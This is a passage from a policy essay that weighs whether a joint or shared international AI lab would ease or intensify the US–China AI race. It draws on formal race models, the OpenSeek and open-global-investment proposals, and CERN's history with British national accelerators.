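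A safety centre with access to both American and Chinese models would show how close the two countries' models are in capability. If the centre confirmed that Chinese models were as much as nine months behind, both sides would have less reason to hurry. If it found that the two were nearly level, publishing the result could make the race worse. Keeping the result secret could also do harm, because a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

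The laggard's capability and hostility also matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the laggard is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If it is fairly capable and highly hostile, it cuts corners to try to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up.

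Moderate hostility is the more plausible assumption for a lab run by bridge powers, most of which are American allies. Such a lab would probably behave well while it was behind and would be more worrying if it caught up. China is closer to the hostile and capable laggard. If research leaked from a shared lab and helped Chinese developers catch up, it could in principle make them more careful. Few American officials would find that reassuring, and the other models give less reason to hope for it, because in them a narrower lead makes the leader take more risk.

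*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people gamble when they are losing. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew how much time was left to catch up. Falling behind drove players toward the unsafe option, whereas in the standard contest the weaker lab reduces its effort. However, the players were individuals in a stylised game, and a government-funded lab with no need to win might be more patient.

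### Newer models of AI races

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the months between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Speed improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. In the baseline, three labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't offer them as estimates. The changes between rows are more useful than the levels:

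| Case | Compute spent on capability | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, arrival date matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative danger by more than a certain hurdle:

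hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the share of the total value at stake that goes only to the winner. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. With three labs, 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. Halving π has the same effect on the hurdle as halving κ, so the fourth row of the table shows the effect of halving either one. Three labs with π halved run slightly less risk than two labs with the full π.

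Gan's labs each race harder as their number grows, whereas labs in the standard contest each spend less. This is partly because Gan's baseline divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so each bears less of the danger from its own speed when there are more of them. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then declines. Total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one lab to five. An extra competitor therefore adds to the total in both models, and only the response of the existing labs is uncertain.

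Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, and that rivals may even speed up in response. This limits how much a shared lab could slow the others by setting an example. If the labs start out equal, rivals respond to slight restraint by slowing down only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 8 times for four, so adding a cautious fourth lab would make it harder for that lab's caution to spread.

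Openness is more promising in theory. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. A shared lab that published alone would not have this effect, since its rivals would keep their own findings secret. Even publication by all domestic labs would not be enough if they delayed it, withheld some research, or had foreign rivals that read their findings without publishing their own.

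Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider an industry with a fixed pool of resources, so adding labs divides the pool instead of enlarging it. Having more labs then shifts resources from safety to speed and increases the danger. If a shared lab took chips and researchers from national labs, total spending would stay constant, but more of it might go to speed.

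The most encouraging result for supporters of a shared lab comes from the same economists, who find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments, as can consolidation. One way public entry could help is by letting a careful lab sometimes win in place of a careless one. Suppose private labs cause a disaster in 50% of the races they win. If a public lab wins a fifth of the races and causes a disaster in 10% of those, the overall risk falls to 42%, as long as the private labs don't react. If they respond by cutting safety until their own risk reaches 60%, the overall risk returns to 50%. This only works if the public lab has a real chance of winning.

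More labs can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a company may hold back its AI to learn from a rival's experience with a similar system. But if being first is valuable, companies deploy too early, and they are more likely to do so when their technologies are closely related. A shared lab that gave all its members the same method would make their technologies more closely related.

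*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two rival firms can restrain themselves without a regulator. Each firm can adjust its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when the danger is low, they can stay level with safety knowledge when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but in one version of the model racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

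This strengthens the case for a safety centre, which could speed up safety research and reveal what companies have built internally. Trust would also matter. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that may doubt each other's rationality. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust an endless race is unlikely. A shared lab could build trust among the scientists who work there, but in this model the people who decide when to stop are the ones who need to trust each other.

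### When labs coordinate their research

Models of a race for one prize leave out most of what labs learn from each other. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) focuses on this learning. In its model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. Each firm's research lowers its own production costs, and a fraction β of that research also lowers its rival's. If β is 0.2, one unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by 0.2.

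The price is a − bQ, where Q is total output. Each firm's unit cost before research is A, and x units of research cost γx²/2. The amounts of research per firm are:

deciding separately: (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

deciding jointly: (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

If a − A = 100, b = 1, γ = 2 and the spillover is small (0.2), each firm does 26.3 units of research when the firms decide separately and 15.9 when they decide jointly. If the spillover is large (0.8), joint decisions raise each firm's research from 17.5 units to 31.3. Separate and joint decisions lead to the same amount of research when the spillover is 0.5.

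This happens because firms deciding separately ignore their effect on each other. When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, the research mainly takes sales from that rival, so partners who care about joint profit do less of it. When much of it leaks, it mostly helps the rival. Firms acting alone then hold back because they can't charge for the benefit, and cooperation removes that reluctance.

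Spillovers from a shared lab would probably be large. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that generic research leaks more than applied development, and that spillovers are higher among partners than among firms that don't cooperate. Spillovers can reach 1, meaning complete communication, in an integrated laboratory. Basic research in a common building fits this description, so the model suggests that members would do more research together than separately. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin count this as a benefit, because in their example even cooperating firms do less research than would be best for society. Someone who thinks the frontier is already moving too fast would consider the same increase harmful.

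The model only partly fits a coexistence lab. Its two cooperating firms set all their research jointly, while governments with a shared lab would make joint decisions only about that lab and leave national labs to make their own. The two firms also make up the whole industry, whereas bridge powers could coordinate perfectly and still face American and Chinese labs that had agreed to nothing. Finally, the product market in the model has no single prize and no risk of disaster, so a firm that does more research endangers nobody.

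*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* comes closer, because its firms run joint and separate research side by side. When partners share information, both kinds of research benefit, and each reinforces the other. For two competing firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and the share rises with spillovers. If a shared AI lab makes national research more productive, members have a reason to spend more at home, which makes the shared lab less likely to displace national work.

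Sharing discoveries could reduce racing if it were conditional on restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology. The pact can be self-enforcing in some circumstances, but when technological leadership is very valuable, the gap between the rivals must also be within a suitable range. A coexistence lab that shares its discoveries while members' national labs continue at full speed gives away what the leader could have offered in exchange for restraint.

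### One Western project and the race with China

A merger large enough to end racing inside the West could still make the race with China worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, examines this possibility. A single project would have less reason to hurry because it would have no Western competitor, but the improvement might be modest. Teams within it could still compete, and governments could regulate several labs instead of combining them. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

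The effect on China depends largely on the American lead. As with Intelsat for AGI, the hope is that pooled computing power would buy enough of a lead to slow down later, so speeding up now might reduce racing overall. Forethought gives several reasons why this could fail:

- China might combine its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently.
- Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the Western project.
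- China might try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.
- Leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause.

Theft could also shrink the lead. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would be a more attractive target. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would intensify racing between the US and China. It thinks such a project would probably be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but stresses that this view could easily be wrong.

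As Forethought acknowledges, the argument would change if China lacked the computing power to respond. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, which partly supports this view. But that advantage has not so far produced a lead long enough for a comfortable pause, and merging American labs could put more chips to work on one model but would not increase the American total.

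A national pause has the same weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between countries, finds that a government acting alone is exposed to foreign progress, and that domestic rules on the pace of AI development can even raise global risk. Mutual restraint benefits both countries, but it lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time is shorter when the countries are closer in capability. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead both a frontrunner and a laggard to accept a moratorium.

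A joint lab alongside national labs would not end racing inside the West or extend the American lead, and it could alarm China if it looked like part of an American bloc. But it would avoid the concentration of power that worries Forethought most. If it were independent of the US government, it might also give China less reason to respond than a merger of American labs would.

### Which way each quantity moves

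| Quantity | What a coexistence lab does to it | Likely effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Raises it by one if the lab reaches the frontier, minus any frontier labs that members close | More total effort and usually more risk, though some rivals may ease off |
| Prize gap | Lowers it for countries with guaranteed access | Less effort and less risk from those countries |
| Leader's margin | No change while the lab is far behind, smaller if it becomes a close second | A smaller margin makes the leader take more risk |
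| Hostility | Lowers it among members, may raise it toward outsiders | Risk rises and falls with hostility |
| Knowledge of rivals | Raises it if the lab can test their models | Less risk if the gap is wide, more if it is narrow |
| Spillover | Raises it among members, and more widely if the lab publishes | Faster research, unless sharing comes with a promise of restraint |
| Speed of safety research | Raises it if the lab does this work | Restraint becomes easier to sustain |

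The size of the first two effects depends on who counts as a competitor. If the race is between two countries, adding an equal third contender raises total effort in the standard contest by a third, and the prize gap has to shrink by 25% for every contender to cancel the increase. If the race is among the seven companies at the top of the September ranking, an equal eighth raises total effort by only about 2%, and a 2% smaller prize gap cancels it. The corresponding reductions in enmity in the simplest version of *Racing to the Precipice* are larger, a third for the two countries and an eighth for the seven companies. In both models another entrant does less harm in a crowded race, but the prize gap has to shrink for the American and Chinese labs already competing, and most plans for a catch-up lab promise access only to members.

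## Guaranteed access as insurance against losing

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, want the United States and China to back the world's best AI lab together. Most plans for a catch-up lab leave both countries out. Guaranteed access to the lab's models would work like insurance for each country against losing the race to the other.

### The case for OpenSeek

A country could lose a war outright to a rival whose AI gives it overwhelming military strength, so a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack before the gap widens. Goldstein and Salib therefore think both countries would be safer if they obtained such AI at the same time.

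Arms control usually works by limiting weapons. The US and Russia, for example, agreed in the New START treaty to halve their strategic missile launchers. Goldstein and Salib think this approach would fail for AI, because a government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, while one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth it might bring.

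AI does have one advantage over missiles, which is that a finished model costs almost nothing to copy. A leader could let its rival catch up at once by handing over the weights. The difficulty is trust, because a state could share a good model and hide a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to build the best model together. They call their example OpenSeek, and it has four main features:

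- It would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and offer researchers the highest pay.
- Both governments would channel their AI investment into it, giving it the world's largest stock of computing power.
- It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values.
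- The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

An earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), suggests one American and one Chinese chief executive, equal control for the two governments, and equal shares of the profits through taxes. Neither essay proposes banning other labs, so OpenSeek is a coexistence design, though it would begin by merging two competitors.

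If the insurance worked completely, it could slow the race a great deal. Gan models a case where arriving first no longer improves a lab's chance of the prize, so each lab expects the same payoff as if they had all agreed to split it equally. In his three-lab baseline, this lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 55 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, about 91% of the reduction that a common rule on speed achieves. That share falls to 39% if each lab first has to bear all the danger that its own speed creates. Gan's labs are commercial, but his results suggest that an agreement to share could slow a race without any limit on speed.

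### Do states race because they fear losing?

Some governments also want to win. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) describes an American bid for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Joining OpenSeek would protect a government with that aim from defeat, but it would also take away its chance of victory. Goldstein and Salib accept this and think that "giving up a shot at ruling the world" is worthwhile.

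China's motives are less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the US to superintelligence. They see no secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and no public statements by China that would fit such an effort. If they are right, guaranteeing China access would not reduce its racing much today. It might prevent some racing later, because they also think American talk of a race could push China into one.

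Companies have different fears from governments. Google could lose customers to OpenSeek even if the US government had full access to OpenSeek's models, and it might speed up because its new competitor had two governments behind it. This is a serious gap in the argument, because companies pay for most frontier development and a treaty that insures only states would not ease commercial competition.

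### Can the lab stay ahead of national labs?

The insurance OpenSeek provides depends on how good its best model is. If Google built a better model, the US could get access to it and China could not, so China would have the same reason to race as before. Goldstein and Salib call it "vital" that the joint lab remain at the frontier.

A good choice of partner can quickly go out of date. They named DeepSeek as their example in April 2025, but by September 2026 it was not among the seven companies at the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking. A lab founded today might choose Moonshot instead, but it would face the same problem a year later.

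Money is a bigger obstacle. OpenSeek would have to overtake Google to own the world's largest stock of AI chips. Goldstein and Salib expect governments to pay for this, but the two governments would have to match the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American companies are spending, or force some of that investment into the joint lab.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that any international project now feasible would be large enough to gain a commanding lead, and questions whether it could move as fast as a company. OpenSeek would not need a commanding lead, because its members would be insured as long as no other lab had a better model. But one release from a competitor could erase a narrow lead, so members would have to keep checking whether they were still insured.

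They could not answer this by looking at products on sale, because leading companies have stronger models than the ones they release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compares American and Chinese progress using publicly released models, as in its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). A Chinese official could see OpenSeek beat every public American model and still suspect that Anthropic had a better one it hadn't released. Even a modest hidden lead would matter, because in Gan's baseline a six-month head start raises a lab's chance of beating one otherwise equal rival from 50% to about 61%.

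Goldstein and Salib respond to the worry about secret racing by arguing that the most powerful systems will probably need very large computing clusters, which are hard to hide. They add that the two countries would need to be open only about their best models. If both countries were confident that OpenSeek's model was the best, they could worry much less about other labs.

The point about clusters is reasonable, but a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a secret model or answering customers' questions, and the US has many data centres with legitimate uses. The rest of the reply is close to circular, because nobody can be confident that OpenSeek is best without knowing what the other labs have. Clusters may also become less informative if, as Rendall and colleagues think likely, better algorithms eventually let developers build superintelligence on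 widely accessible hardware.

A simple example shows how confident members would need to be that no rival has secretly built a better model. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and sharing the frontier is worth 70. Two equal rivals that race each expect 60. A member that relies on the shared lab gets 70 if the shared model is the best, but only 20 if its rival has secretly built a better one. Relying on the lab is therefore better than racing only if the member is more than 80% sure that its rival has no such model. A less confident member would start its own secret programme, and the other side would have good reason to do the same if it found out.

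Inspections could reduce the doubt. Goldstein and Salib cite those under New START, though they acknowledge that the treaty's verification arrangements later broke down. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), however, treats hard commitments to share AI's benefits as probably infeasible for technical reasons, and suggests softer measures such as joint safety research. Those might build trust, but a country that fears losing a war would want a firmer guarantee.

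### Equal access with unequal chips

Two countries with the same model can still have very different amounts of AI. Each running copy needs chips, so a country with more chips can put more copies to work on research, cyberattacks or weapons design. This is why Goldstein and Salib want to split inference compute.

The US has about seven units of computing power for every one in China, so an equal split would give each country four and require the US to hand over 43% of what it has. Goldstein and Salib don't specify whether the split would cover each country's whole supply or only the joint lab's chips. Splitting only the lab's chips would be easier to negotiate, but the US would keep its advantage everywhere else and could run many more copies of the shared model than China.

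Current American proposals take the opposite approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US to reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It considers a grand bargain to end most US–China competition over AI unrealistic and undesirable. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support talks about shared technical dangers but would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, while OpenSeek would require agreement on both.

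A version of this dispute hindered even the first official talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. China's interest in chips fits Goldstein and Salib's point that a model is of little use without the means to run it.

The country with more chips could turn the shared base model into a stronger system than its rival's, because developers now get much of a model's ability from training that follows the base model. Each side would also know a lot about the other's AI, since both would build on the same model. Rendall and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate frontier systems with cleverly designed inputs, and a country that holds the base model can practise such attacks at home before trying them on its rival. Equal exposure might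 deter both sides from attacking, or it might tempt one to strike first.

### Would a country with a large lead agree?

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts at the beginning may reasonably choose to run. If both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

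The numbers used above give the same result. Racing is worth more than the 70 from sharing only if a country's chance of winning is above 62.5%. A country with a 50% chance expects only 60 from racing, so it should share. If its chance rises to 80%, it expects 84 and should race. By this reasoning, a joint lab appeals least to the country most likely to win, whose participation matters most.

The risk of a disaster for everyone could persuade the leading country to join, and if it is confident of winning, that risk is a better reason than fear of losing. Suppose the race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A country with an 80% chance of beating its rival would expect only about 59 from racing, less than the 70 it would get by sharing. Even a country certain to beat its rival would expect exactly 70, so it would gain nothing by racing. This assumes that the 70 from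 sharing already accounts for any danger from the joint lab, which could also lose control of its AI.

Goldstein and Salib also consider races with momentum, in which each extra step ahead is worth more than the previous one. A 5% better AI might bring a 5% advantage, while a 10% better one brings 20%. They argue that pulling slightly ahead brings the least gain when rivals are equal, and that the other side can cancel this gain by matching the investment. This argument is weaker than it looks because, if a 5% lead this year lets a country build a 10% lead next year, the first lead is worth more than its immediate 5% advantage. Recursive self-improvement would make such compounding more likely.

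In the race models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. This seems to contradict the footrace, but the states in those models have no option to cancel the race. Close competition can make racing most intense and a truce most valuable at the same time, so the outcome depends a good deal on whether the two sides can make and keep an agreement while they are level.

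That opportunity may not last long. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a popular text ranking, and it cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the US lead might have collapsed. In November, Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution, put that lead at six to nine months. A joint lab might have looked attractive to Washington in July and unnecessary by November, and negotiating one would probably take longer than four months. The two governments might agree more easily if neither was sure who would be ahead when the lab opened.

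### What if the main rival stays outside?

Many plans would insure American allies and leave China out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and private companies. The paper expects the partnership to have a clear lead, because its members make most or all of the most advanced chips and have more AI talent than any alternative. If the US excluded its allies, they could withhold their resources from an American project and build a joint project without the US.

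Such a partnership would mostly insure allies against being cut off by AI companies, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes as a possible result of a dispute over taxes or regulation. It would not make losing any less harmful to China, which might find a partnership built to hold a clear lead more threatening than several competing companies. The plan's own reasoning does suggest one benefit, which is that an adversary would find it harder to portray a joint project as an illegitimate unilateral one.

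Allies also have some protection already from open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent ones matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). That lag is down from six to ten months through most of 2025, though it is somewhat longer on extended tasks. A country without a shared lab can therefore expect something close to the frontier within a year, as long as developers keep publishing weights. Guaranteed access would save it those months and protect it if open releases stopped. Both benefits are valuable, but they are much smaller than the difference between survival and defeat that Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

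The security of this insurance also depends on how members access the model. If the lab runs the model centrally, the country that hosts the data centres can switch the service off. Giving every member the weights avoids this risk, because nobody can take them back. But each member can then develop the model further in its own national labs, which makes it harder for the shared lab to stay ahead of them.

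### Shares in the winner

Bostrom proposes a way to insure countries against losing the race without creating a new lab. Under open global investment, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rival governments. Each foreign country's stake might be capped at 20%. Some shares would carry extra votes, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI.

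The payout depends on how much of the winning company the losing country owns. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth 20, and that 60 of the winner's 100 is company profit. If China owns 20% of the winning American company, it receives 12 of that profit and the US receives 12 less. Ignoring the price of the shares, the gap between winning and losing falls from 80 to 68 for each country. If Americans also own 20% of the leading Chinese company, both gaps fall to 56. Even if each side owned half of the other's company, a gap of 20 would remain, because the winner would still have the military and political power.

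Investors would also need to believe that the US would not seize the company once it became valuable. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests laws, treaties and data centres in several countries. He also considers remote switches that several countries would control together. For example, if ten countries held keys and the data centres could run only while at least four kept sending approval, no single country could shut them down, but seven could. OpenSeek would have only two members, so a similar system would either give each a veto or leave each unable to stop the other.

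Bostrom prefers to rely on property rights because they are well established and rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to defend them. The arrangement would also be quick to set up. Alphabet and Meta already trade publicly, so the present system roughly approximates it. The plan needs no large government budget and adds no competitor to the race. Investors could buy shares in every likely winner, which would make them care less about which company came first, though the companies' managers might still care a lot.

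Bostrom expects foreign ownership of shares to reduce the urgency or scale of rival projects only at the margin, unless the danger of racing became overwhelmingly clear. Even if China were heavily invested and trusted the US to respect its property, it might build its own AGI because the US could restrict sales of the best models. Bostrom's modest claim about shares is more plausible than the hope that a joint lab would remove the fear of losing. But a government afraid of military defeat would much rather have the model than the money from shares.

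### Conditions for the insurance to work

The argument for guaranteed access succeeds if five conditions hold together. They are easier to meet in some designs than in others:

| Condition | OpenSeek | US-led project with allies | Lab run by bridge powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main rivals are members | Yes | No, China is outside | No, the US and China are both outside |
| The lab has the best model | Only if it overtakes the richest American companies | Likely if those companies take part | Unlikely |
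| Members can check this | Difficult, since both countries could hide models | Easier for American companies, difficult for China | Members could probably tell that it was behind |
| Members can run enough copies | Only if the US gives up many chips | Probably, if the US shares its chips | Limited by the members' small supply |
| The leading country wants to join | Only if its lead is small or it fears a disaster | More likely, since it would stay in charge | The leading country isn't asked |

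OpenSeek is the only one of the three that would insure both main rivals, but it is also the hardest to establish. The allied project is more practical, but it covers countries that were not driving the race. A bridge-power lab could offer secure access to a good model. That may be enough for a hospital or a tax office but too little for a defence ministry worried about falling behind the frontier.

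The second condition also makes it a problem for OpenSeek to coexist with national labs. Governments could protect OpenSeek's position by merging more national labs into it, limiting the size of outside training runs, or requiring any lab that overtook it to hand over the better model. Each step would make the insurance more reliable but move the plan closer to a monopoly. If governments took none of these steps, OpenSeek would have to race the national labs, outspending and outpacing every one of them, to keep its promise.

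## Pooling talent and money: the experience of CERN

The governments behind a bridge-power lab could hire people away from OpenAI or DeepSeek, though they could not shut those companies down. Supporters hope that a shared lab would draw scarce researchers and money out of competing programmes, leaving those programmes less able to race. Critics reply that it would bid for the same people, so national labs would pay more to keep them and total spending would rise.

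A joint lab could draw researchers away from national labs and raise those labs' spending at the same time. Suppose national labs employ all 1,000 people in the world who can lead frontier research, at one unit of pay each, and a joint lab hires 100 of them. If national labs raise pay by 20% to keep the other 900, their wage bill rises from 1,000 to 1,080 units, although they employ a tenth fewer people. The supply of leading researchers grows only as universities and companies train more, so for the first few years most of the extra money would go into salaries rather than research.

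What the 100 do in their new jobs also matters. If they work on safety, national labs lose their help with capability, but if they build a competing model, they are still racing.

### How to measure displacement

For money, one can define a rate:

displacement rate = cuts in members' national programmes caused by the shared lab ÷ members' contributions to the shared lab

If members contribute $10 billion and cut $4 billion at home because of it, the rate is 40%. At 100%, the shared lab adds nothing to its members' total spending. The rate can be negative if members spend more at home to make use of what the shared lab produces.

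It is hard to show that the shared lab caused the cuts, because a government may also close a national lab when its equipment is old or tax revenue falls short. Separating these causes requires an estimate of what members would have spent without the shared lab, based on earlier budgets, similar countries that didn't join, or ministers' own explanations. Likewise, a joint AI lab that hires a professor from Montreal takes nobody away from OpenAI unless OpenAI would have hired her, and even then OpenAI may find someone as good.

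CERN has worked alongside national physics labs since 1954. In that time, governments have built, closed and replaced several of those labs, and British ministers explained Britain's closures in Parliament.

### A laboratory to keep physicists in Europe

After the Second World War, many European physicists left for the better-equipped United States. *Cern's Early History Revisited* (Khan, 2005) reports that the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a new European laboratory in December 1949 to halt this exodus. According to CERN's anniversary history, the founders hoped that accelerators like the American ones would "stem the brain drain". They also wanted to share the rising cost of the machines.

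The US helped CERN get started. The American physicist I. I. Rabi won support for regional laboratories at a UNESCO conference in 1950. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, note that Rabi also endorsed a report on using science for American foreign policy, including the containment of communism in Europe. In 1953, the French communist press attacked CERN as a scheme to put European talent at the service of the United States. It also accused one of CERN's organisers of promoting the multinational laboratory at the expense of national ones, such as the one Irène Joliot-Curie was building at Orsay.

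Seifert, who supports a CERN for AI, suggests that a large laboratory without reactors also suited American officials because it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He guesses that CERN may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years. If so, it would be a precedent for drawing talent out of a dangerous race. But Seifert calls his essay a patchwork of inferences, and France still tested a bomb in 1960.

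Twelve states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Under the version in force since 1971, CERN's laboratories should also avoid duplicating members' national research as far as their aims allow. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and no member has to share information if it thinks doing so would harm its security.

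CERN's funding rules matter just as much for displacement. Each member pays a share based on its average national income over three years, and the Council resets the shares every three years. Each member has one vote on the Council, which can adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, so a government that loses the vote still has to pay. This gives physicists enough certainty to plan machines that take a decade to build. It also puts national labs at a disadvantage when money is short, because a government can cut its own lab's funding without breaking a treaty.

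### Britain closes two accelerators

Britain gave up very little of its national accelerator programme in CERN's first dozen years. When it joined, it already had accelerators at the Harwell laboratory and at four universities. *Godfrey Stafford* (McCubbin, 2022), a biography of a British laboratory director, describes how several of Harwell's main accelerator experts moved to CERN in Geneva, including John Adams, who led the construction of its first large machine. But Britain still built two more national accelerators: Nimrod near Oxford, which started in 1963, and NINA in north-west England, which started in 1966.

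CERN's next accelerator competed with Britain's national labs for money. Physicists rate accelerators by the energy they give each particle, in billions of electronvolts (GeV). Britain's Nimrod reached 8 GeV and CERN's existing machine 28 GeV, and CERN now wanted to build one that reached 300 GeV. Britain's Science Research Council, which was responsible for both the national labs and CERN, offered to pay for British participation by cutting about £6 million from a domestic budget of about £18 million. That would have closed at least one of the two national accelerators and probably both. In June 1968 the government still refused to join the project, citing the cost.

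Britain changed its mind after an election and a cheaper CERN design. In December 1970 the education secretary, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament that Britain would take part "without additional public expenditure" (Hansard, the official record, 1970). Two weeks later she said that the cuts to fund it would fall mainly on the two national nuclear physics laboratories (Hansard, 1970). The displacement rate for this project was therefore close to 100%, at least on paper, since Britain's whole share came out of other British science.

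NINA shut down in March 1977. Shirley Williams, the education secretary, said that the council had closed it "in view of alternative facilities available through international collaboration", and that Nimrod would soon close too (Hansard, 1978).

The case is less clear because Britain would probably have closed or replaced both machines at some point even without CERN, as they were far less powerful than the new one. Britain had designed a replacement, a collider called EPIC that would have cost over £20 million, and the research council wanted European partners to pay about a third. In October 1975 West Germany approved a similar machine of its own, PETRA, and EPIC was abandoned. West Germany was also a member of CERN, so one member's national lab displaced another's.

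Only some of the savings went to CERN. Williams said the closures would release funds for other research, particularly engineering, and the council's total allocation was rising in real terms. Displacement can also be temporary if the national lab finds another purpose. Nimrod's site became a national source of neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. Britain had dropped plans for a national research reactor and joined a shared one at Grenoble in 1973, but three years later its physicists proposed the new neutron source at home.

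Closing national facilities to fund a shared one can also send researchers elsewhere. When NINA closed, some of the researchers who had used its light to study molecules left for Stanford and Brookhaven in the United States, according to STFC's *The Early Days of NINA SRS*. Thatcher had expected no substantial change in scientists' employment, but CERN was no substitute for these researchers because their work was not particle physics. If Europe closed its national AI programmes to fund a shared lab, some of their staff might likewise prefer Google to the shared lab.

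By the mid-1970s, nearly half of Britain's spending on large facilities for physicists appears to have gone to international ones. Europhysics News (1976) put spending on central facilities for British physicists at over £35 million, most of it in the research council's own laboratories, and spending on access to international facilities at over £30 million. These totals include telescopes and reactors as well as accelerators.

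The treaty gave CERN some protection in later crises. When the research council planned to cut nuclear and particle physics by about 10% in 1991, it considered closing a national facility at Daresbury, according to Europhysics News' *UK Nuclear Physics Threatened* (1991). But the protection had limits. During a funding squeeze in the 1980s, Stevenson's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN* reported that Britain might leave CERN and stop supporting particle physics altogether.

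### Dubna and Serpukhov

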